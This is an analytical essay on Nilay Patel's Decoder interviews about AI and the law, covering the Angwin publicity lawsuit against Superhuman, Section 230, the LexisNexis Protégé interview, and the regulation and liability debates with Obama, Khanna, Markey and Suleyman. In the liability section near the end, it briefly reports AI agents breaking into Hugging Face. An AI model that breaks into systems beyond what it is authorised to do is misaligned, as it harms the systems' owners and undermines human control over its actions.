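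The wording of California's statute gives the company another possible defense. The law covers names used "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or used to advertise or sell products or services. The first phrase omits services, and a Grammarly subscription is arguably a service. Customers saw Angwin's name only after paying, so the company could argue that it didn't use her name to advertise or sell the subscription. Angwin alleges that the names were central to what Superhuman was selling, and her common-law claim doesn't depend on the statute's wording. In a comparable dispute, the people-search company Spokeo agreed to pay $10 million over teaser profiles that helped sell its subscriptions, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*. That was a preliminary settlement, so it doesn't bind Koeltl, and Spokeo's teasers were closer to conventional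 advertising than Superhuman's use of names was.

California law partly settles Patel's question about money. A successful plaintiff under the statute gets at least $750, or actual damages if they are higher, plus any profits from the use of the name. For a class of 1,000 people, the minimum would total $750,000. A much larger award would probably depend on profits. Angwin alleges that Superhuman earned millions from subscriptions that included the tool, while Mehrotra says almost nobody used it.

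### Section 230's exception for intellectual property

Neither man mentioned Section 230. If Superhuman raised it, Angwin could cite the clause under which the statute does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". Because of that clause, copyright owners can sue platforms over users' uploads, which is partly why YouTube, where Mehrotra was once chief product officer, has such an elaborate system for finding copied music. Everyone accepts that the clause covers federal copyright, patent and trademark law, but appeals courts disagree about whether it also covers state law, the main source of the right of publicity.

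The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that Section 230's exception for intellectual property doesn't cover state law. The judges reasoned that state intellectual property laws vary so much that applying them would defeat Congress's aim of sparing websites from 50 sets of rules. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, had found a security-camera picture of herself in a dating advert on Facebook. Two of the three judges said that "any law" included state law and that her publicity claim concerned intellectual property, so Section 230 didn't block it.

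Angwin sued in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. That court had not settled the question when a Manhattan federal judge faced it in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a model's suit over the use of her picture. The judge avoided the disagreement about state law by holding that New York's statute protects privacy and therefore isn't an intellectual property law. Section 230 then protected the online retailers that had displayed the picture. This reasoning could hurt Angwin, because her complaint describes California's right of publicity as "a privacy right".

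Courts elsewhere may reach the issue in other cases over AI and identity. The country singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians are suing Suno, an AI music company, in Massachusetts for exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The appeals court there suggested in 2007 that state claims fall within the exception, but did not examine the question closely.

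Angwin may never need the exception, because Section 230 applies only if the information came from a provider other than the defendant, as Koeltl has already written in *Ynfante v. Google LLC*. The experts didn't write the advice. The subscriber supplied a draft but didn't ask for Angwin, whereas a Grok user at least chooses the victim. The most plausible other provider is the company behind the language model, since Mehrotra told Patel that the names "came right from the popular LLMs". Even that argument is weak, because Superhuman decided to ask the model for experts and chose to present the results as the experts' ideas, so it can't easily claim that it had no part in developing them.

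Patel's main legal point was that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok had built systems to respond to copyright law, but "our names and faces" weren't covered. In his view, AI is collapsing the distinction between copyright and likeness faster than ever. He described European proposals to extend copyright to a person's likeness, which would let people use the existing systems instead of "hoping that the United States Congress in 2026" could agree on new protection. He explained why people find the idea attractive but didn't clearly endorse it.

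### How Patel presses a guest

Patel often presses guests to apply a general statement to something specific. He did this with Mehrotra's account of decision-making and with a Superhuman caption from the South by Southwest festival that said taste and judgment were "more valuable than ever" in the AI era. Patel asked whether that meant dollars, because "dollars are what I pay my mortgage in". Mehrotra said the slogan was about Grammarly's users. He eventually suggested that Patel might find 1,000 people willing to pay him $100 a year for an AI editor. Patel replied that his producers, who have worked with him for years, struggle to write like him.

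Patel also tests defences the guest hasn't offered. He suggested that Superhuman might say it had never generated Angwin's name until she went looking for it, much as OpenAI has argued about The New York Times's prompts. Mehrotra wouldn't adopt this defence, but he confirmed that the company had logged the tool's interactions and would have to produce records in the lawsuit. Those logs could show whose names appeared and how often, which arguing about attribution would not have revealed.

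Patel was less convincing when he moved from Expert Review to AI in general. He cited an NBC News poll in which AI was less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and said this was because people find AI extractive. Mehrotra thought people were afraid for their jobs, and observed that most people aren't creators. Patel said that replacing workers with a system trained on their work is itself extraction. That may be a reasonable moral argument, but it doesn't show what the people polled were thinking.

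One criticism of the interview is that Patel's anger made Mehrotra look reasonable. This seems partly fair, because Mehrotra kept apologising and agreeing that the feature was bad, so each further question about its quality let him sound contrite without conceding anything about the law. Much of the press saw it differently, as the headline of AppleInsider's *Grammarly CEO steps on same rake over and over in embarrassing interview* suggests, though its writer sympathised with Patel "as a human journalist" and was hardly neutral. In a mailbag episode on 30 April, *How to win — or lose — Decoder* (2026), senior producer Nick Statt put listeners' criticism to Patel, and they discussed the Superhuman interview and other controversial ones.

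Patel disclosed his personal stake but may have understated it. He told Mehrotra that he wasn't in Angwin's lawsuit and hadn't "signed up for the class". But if Koeltl certifies the class she has proposed, everyone who fits its definition will automatically be a member unless they opt out, and Patel appears to fit. He also disclosed that The Verge's owner, Vox Media, has sued the AI company Cohere for copyright infringement and Google over advertising technology.

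### Fitzpatrick and the lawyer who signs

Patel had less at stake personally when he interviewed Sean Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the legal research company LexisNexis, for *LexisNexis CEO says the AI law era is already here*, released on 27 October 2025. Patel recalled that LexisNexis "was basically the library" when he was in law school. Now it was selling an AI system called Protégé. By then, according to the episode's description, AI had caused "just as much chaos and slop in the courts as anywhere else".

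In Decoder's introduction to the interview, Patel said he was concerned that LexisNexis was moving from research tools to "actual legal reasoning". He had Fitzpatrick demonstrate Protégé on questions that had seemed settled until the Trump administration reopened them, such as birthright citizenship. A lawyer still has to do the reasoning when a search tool misses a case, but Protégé can supply an argument that a busy lawyer might simply adopt.

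The lawyer answers to the judge if the argument is wrong. Under federal court rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and a tool's mistakes are no excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. A lawyer who uses Protégé can check its citations before signing, but Angwin and Patel had no chance to check the advice before it went out under their names.

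## Obama, Khanna, Markey and Suleyman on whether government will regulate AI

Patel interviewed Barack Obama in Washington on 30 October 2023, a few hours after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. In *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*, Patel said he wanted to talk to Obama as a constitutional law professor more than as a politician. Many of his questions were about what the First Amendment would allow the government to do.

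Patel told Obama that "We have basically failed to regulate social networks" and that there wasn't even a comprehensive privacy bill. He thought lawmakers could have borrowed from the existing rules for media to regulate social networks, but he said there was "no framework" for AI, where a computer might "confidently lie to us or help us lie at scale".

This was too strong even in 2023, because defamation and fraud law already covered some of those lies. But the country lacked rules that applied before anyone got hurt, and Obama's answer was mostly about such rules. He wanted companies building the most powerful models to disclose their safety tests and let someone independent check them. He called Biden's order the beginning of a framework. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

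### Red Lion and the missing hook

Patel was keen to ask Obama about *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The court upheld an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to give him the time. It also upheld the FCC's Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and air opposing views.

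Patel explained the case by saying that the public owns the airwaves and can set conditions on their use. The court relied more on scarcity. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose among them and could require the winners to share their frequencies. That reasoning does not extend easily to other media. In 1974 the court refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies, and in 1997 it declined to treat the internet like broadcasting.

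Patel asked whether Obama could bring the *Red Lion* framework to the internet. "I think you have to find a different kind of hook," Obama said. He argued that public ownership of the airwaves had really been a way of saying that broadcasting affects everybody, so everybody should have a say. This is a reasonable case for regulation, but it would not get far in court. Newspapers also affected everybody in 1974, when the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring them to print replies from candidates they had criticized.

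Obama also rejected the idea that social networks are common carriers, which must carry everyone's messages as a phone company does. Patel saw a problem either way. Treating platforms as common carriers means the government is telling them they can't make editorial decisions, but if they do make editorial decisions, the First Amendment protects those decisions. Obama's solution was disclosure, so that the public would know what a platform's algorithms amplify even when its choices are legal.

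Discussing AI-generated fakes, Patel asked Obama how the government could require a label for one use of Photoshop and not another. Obama replied that no blanket rule would work. He thought the law should treat a satirical deepfake of a former president differently from a deepfake of a 13-year-old girl.

California soon ran into the problem Patel had described. In 2024 it passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, after a man used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign video. One law restricted people who distributed them, and the other required large platforms to block or label some of them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the law on distributors under the First Amendment and the law on platforms under Section 230. Laws on sexual deepfakes have fared better, and Obama made roughly the same distinction between the two kinds of deepfake.

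### Copyright as speech regulation

Patel worried that lawmakers would try to regulate speech without admitting it. His example was copyright, which he called "the most effective speech regulation on the internet". When Disney says it owns something, he said, everyone agrees to take it down. Obama thought that was because property and money were involved, and Patel replied that it was "maybe less property than money".

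Under a 1998 law, a site that hosts users' uploads avoids paying damages for their infringements only if it removes material promptly when a copyright owner complains. Damages can reach $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful, so sites generally remove the post first, and no judge has to review it. Copyright's fair use doctrine leaves room for criticism and parody, and the Supreme Court has relied on it in rejecting First Amendment challenges to copyright law. But a critic whose video has already been removed has to act to get it restored.

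Patel also predicted that copyright suits were "the thing that will stop AI in its tracks". Obama expected writers and artists to find ways of getting paid, and thought the suits would be a "speed bump" for the companies. So far Obama's prediction looks closer to right. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover the library of pirated books it had kept. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a very large sum for a copyright case, and went on releasing models.

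### Users, toolmakers or distributors

Patel asked Obama whether rules on deepfakes should apply to individuals, toolmakers such as Adobe or Google, or distributors such as Facebook. Obama said the country would have to sort that out. He called himself close to a First Amendment absolutist but pointed out that the law has never protected all speech. He expected courts to work through the exceptions case by case.

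Legislatures have since passed laws aimed at all three targets. Congress's Take It Down Act covers both individuals and platforms. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. California addressed labels with a law requiring large AI providers to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems make. In 2025 it extended the law to require big platforms to preserve such markers from 2027.

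Whom a law targets affects which defence a company can use. A duty on distributors is the most exposed to Section 230, as the California election case showed. A duty on toolmakers is less exposed, but a general-purpose tool such as Photoshop or ChatGPT is hard to regulate by its "main purpose" because it has so many uses.

### Khanna and the companies in his district

In January 2024 Patel interviewed Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose House district includes the headquarters of Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Khanna put the market value of the district's technology companies at $10 trillion. In *Rep. Ro Khanna on what it will take for Congress to regulate*, Patel (2024) said he wanted to know how Khanna represented both those companies and the "regular people" who live there. In their previous conversation, in 2018, Khanna had reminded him that the district had plenty of teachers and firefighters.

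In 2018 Khanna published an "Internet Bill of Rights", a list of privacy and competition principles that he hoped Congress would enact. More than five years later he returned to Decoder to discuss what it would take to regulate AI, privacy and social media.

By December 2025, Khanna had come to think meaningful federal AI legislation was unlikely, according to TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). He concluded that Congress should not block the states from regulating AI, because no one else was making rules.

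### Markey, TikTok and preemption

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a Democrat who has written internet law since the 1990s, appeared on Decoder in December 2025. Much of The Verge's *Sen. Ed Markey wants media companies to fight for the First Amendment* is about broadcasting, but Patel also used TikTok to raise the problem of laws that pass and then go unenforced. Congress had voted to force the app's sale, the Supreme Court had upheld the law, and Trump had told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Markey, who had voted against the law, said his Republican colleagues were "hiding" because they feared Trump.

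Patel thought big technology companies had "escaped almost all regulation" and could outlast anyone who tried to impose it. Unlike struggling media companies, he said, they had unlimited money "to just wait you out". When he asked Markey how to fix the imbalance, Markey didn't accept that there was much of one, because both industries were giving Trump what he wanted. His answer was about courage and didn't address Patel's question about money, since a company can give in to a president and still spend years fighting a regulator or a plaintiff.

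They agreed more closely about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes unease on the right while the ban was pending. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. When Markey spoke to Patel, supporters were trying to attach a new version to the annual defence bill, an effort that also failed. He dared them to test the coalition opposing it.

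Patel asked why an idea that had lost so badly kept returning. He contrasted the "front door" of committees and votes with the "back door" of Trump's circle, and asked about David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Markey had never met Sacks and said he would have a 50% chance of picking him out of a lineup of two. He blamed the industry's money and the self-enrichment of people around Trump, but he couldn't describe how the proposal got from Sacks to Congress.

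On 11 December 2025, the day the episode came out, Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. Markey (2025), in *Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order*, called it the industry's return on its "ample investment in Donald Trump". The order can't cancel a state law by itself. It told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state standards.

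Patel had already said the FCC part made no sense. During Trump's first term, the agency got rid of the federal net neutrality rules by saying it had almost no authority over broadband. Now its chairman, Brendan Carr, was claiming authority over state AI laws on the theory that AI was part of broadband. A federal appeals court had reasoned similarly to Patel in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when it held that an agency that had given up its power to regulate broadband couldn't issue a blanket ban on states doing so.

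### Section 230 bills and the states' laws

Congress has also had chances to answer the central question in Patel's interviews. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a two-page bill to end Section 230 protection against claims involving generative AI. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and the bill went no further.

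The bill was too broad because it covered any claim in which the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. A site that used a language model to translate a user's libellous post might have lost its protection for the libel, even if the translation was perfect. A narrower bill could have defined a company as an information content provider of whatever its model writes.

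Others in Congress have proposed repealing Section 230 altogether. In May 2024 the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill that would have ended it at the end of 2025, hoping the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate over a replacement. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. Neither proposal has become law. If Chris Cox is right that the statute never protected chatbots, repeal would have little effect on AI output, though it would greatly change the rest of the internet.

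The states have done much more. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot companies that fail to take certain precautions, such as having a procedure for users who talk about suicide. A third California law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously.

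That third law bears directly on Patel's subject, because it prevents companies from using "the AI did it" as a defence in California. It doesn't make a company liable for what its chatbot writes, since a plaintiff must still prove fault and causation, and the company can still invoke Section 230 or the First Amendment.

Patel's pessimism about Congress has held up well, with the Take It Down Act as the main exception. ABC News reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. Patel's pessimism fits government as a whole less well, since states have been passing laws and the White House has intervened without legislation.

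### Suleyman and the companies that asked to slow down

Warner was speaking during what looked like such a moment. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered the fullest plan. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the companies, and governments to coordinate the slowdown, eventually with China. Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

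Five days after the labs' announcements, Decoder released *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, Patel's interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In his introduction, Patel said he wanted to know which safety fears Suleyman thought were real, whether alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was adequate, and whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all". He did not include the question of who should pay for harm.

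The rest of the episode's title summarises Suleyman's position that the threats are real "and Anthropic is making it worse". In a Decoder interview earlier that year, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he had criticised Anthropic for talking about its Claude models as though they were conscious.

In 2023, Patel asked Obama whether big AI companies wanted regulation just to protect their position. Obama thought the suspicion was fair but saw "genuine humility" in the executives he had met. By 2026 the suspicion centered more specifically on antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to hold back their products. Hawley accused the companies of wanting an exemption as a reward for frightening everyone. Decoder's notes for the Suleyman episode linked to a Verge article on whether the slowdown was "a safety pact or a cartel".

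The government had also taken action on AI. In June, Patel's episode *Who decides when AI is too dangerous?* covered the "Fable ban", a clash between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the company's new Fable 5 model. The next month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune. Smith's complaint was close to what Patel had said to Markey about the back door.

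On 29 September, two weeks after calling the idea a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported the first deadlines in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

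In July 2023, when Suleyman ran the start-up Inflection AI, it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a plaintiff can cite the promise as evidence of what a careful company would do. But someone harmed by a chatbot can't sue simply because its maker broke a voluntary commitment. The labs seem to want more than voluntary commitments. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on a single day at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits.

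### Can lawsuits do the work of legislation?

If Congress won't write rules, the threat of having to pay damages might make companies careful. Hawley suggested this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He said the industries that federal agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue. When Altman asked whether people could already do so, Hawley said Section 230 didn't protect OpenAI, but no federal law guaranteed that victims could go to court.

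Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic testifying beside Altman, answered that litigation could take a decade or more and that the law had gaps. Nobody knew how copyright applied to AI, or whether Section 230 applied to it at all. Hawley was amazed that anyone could think the courts were slower than Congress, and later events have given him some support. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico reached verdicts against social media companies while the bipartisan bill on children's online safety was still stalled in Congress.

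Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, returned to the argument on the day Decoder released the Suleyman interview, this time criticizing remarks by the investor Joe Lonsdale that Sacks had promoted. Marcus agreed with Lonsdale that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, but objected to using liability as a reason not to regulate. He argued that aviation has both, and that commercial flying would not be safe without detailed rules. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and finance also combine government standards, checks and incident reports with liability. Marcus noted that Hawley had by then come to support both liability and regulation for AI.

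Marcus has the stronger argument, partly for a reason he doesn't spell out. Negligence suits depend on how careful a company should have been, and in *Walters* OpenAI won partly by pointing to its own efforts to reduce errors. Without a legal standard, a judge or jury has to decide after the fact how much effort was enough, and the company has most of the evidence. A rule requiring particular tests would make it easier to prove that a company had skipped them. Damages also deter less when the possible harm is greater than the company could pay for.

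Defenders of liability still have a good reply, which is that lawsuits are already available. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. California could sue without waiting for Congress, but it may wait years for a result, and a settlement could leave the legal question open.

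Patel doesn't seem to have taken a side in the dispute between Marcus and Lonsdale. He told Obama that copyright suits could stop AI, but told Markey that the largest companies can "spin you in litigation until you go away". The reforms he favoured in April 2026, such as a federal privacy law, were closer to what Marcus wants, because a legislature would normally have to write them.
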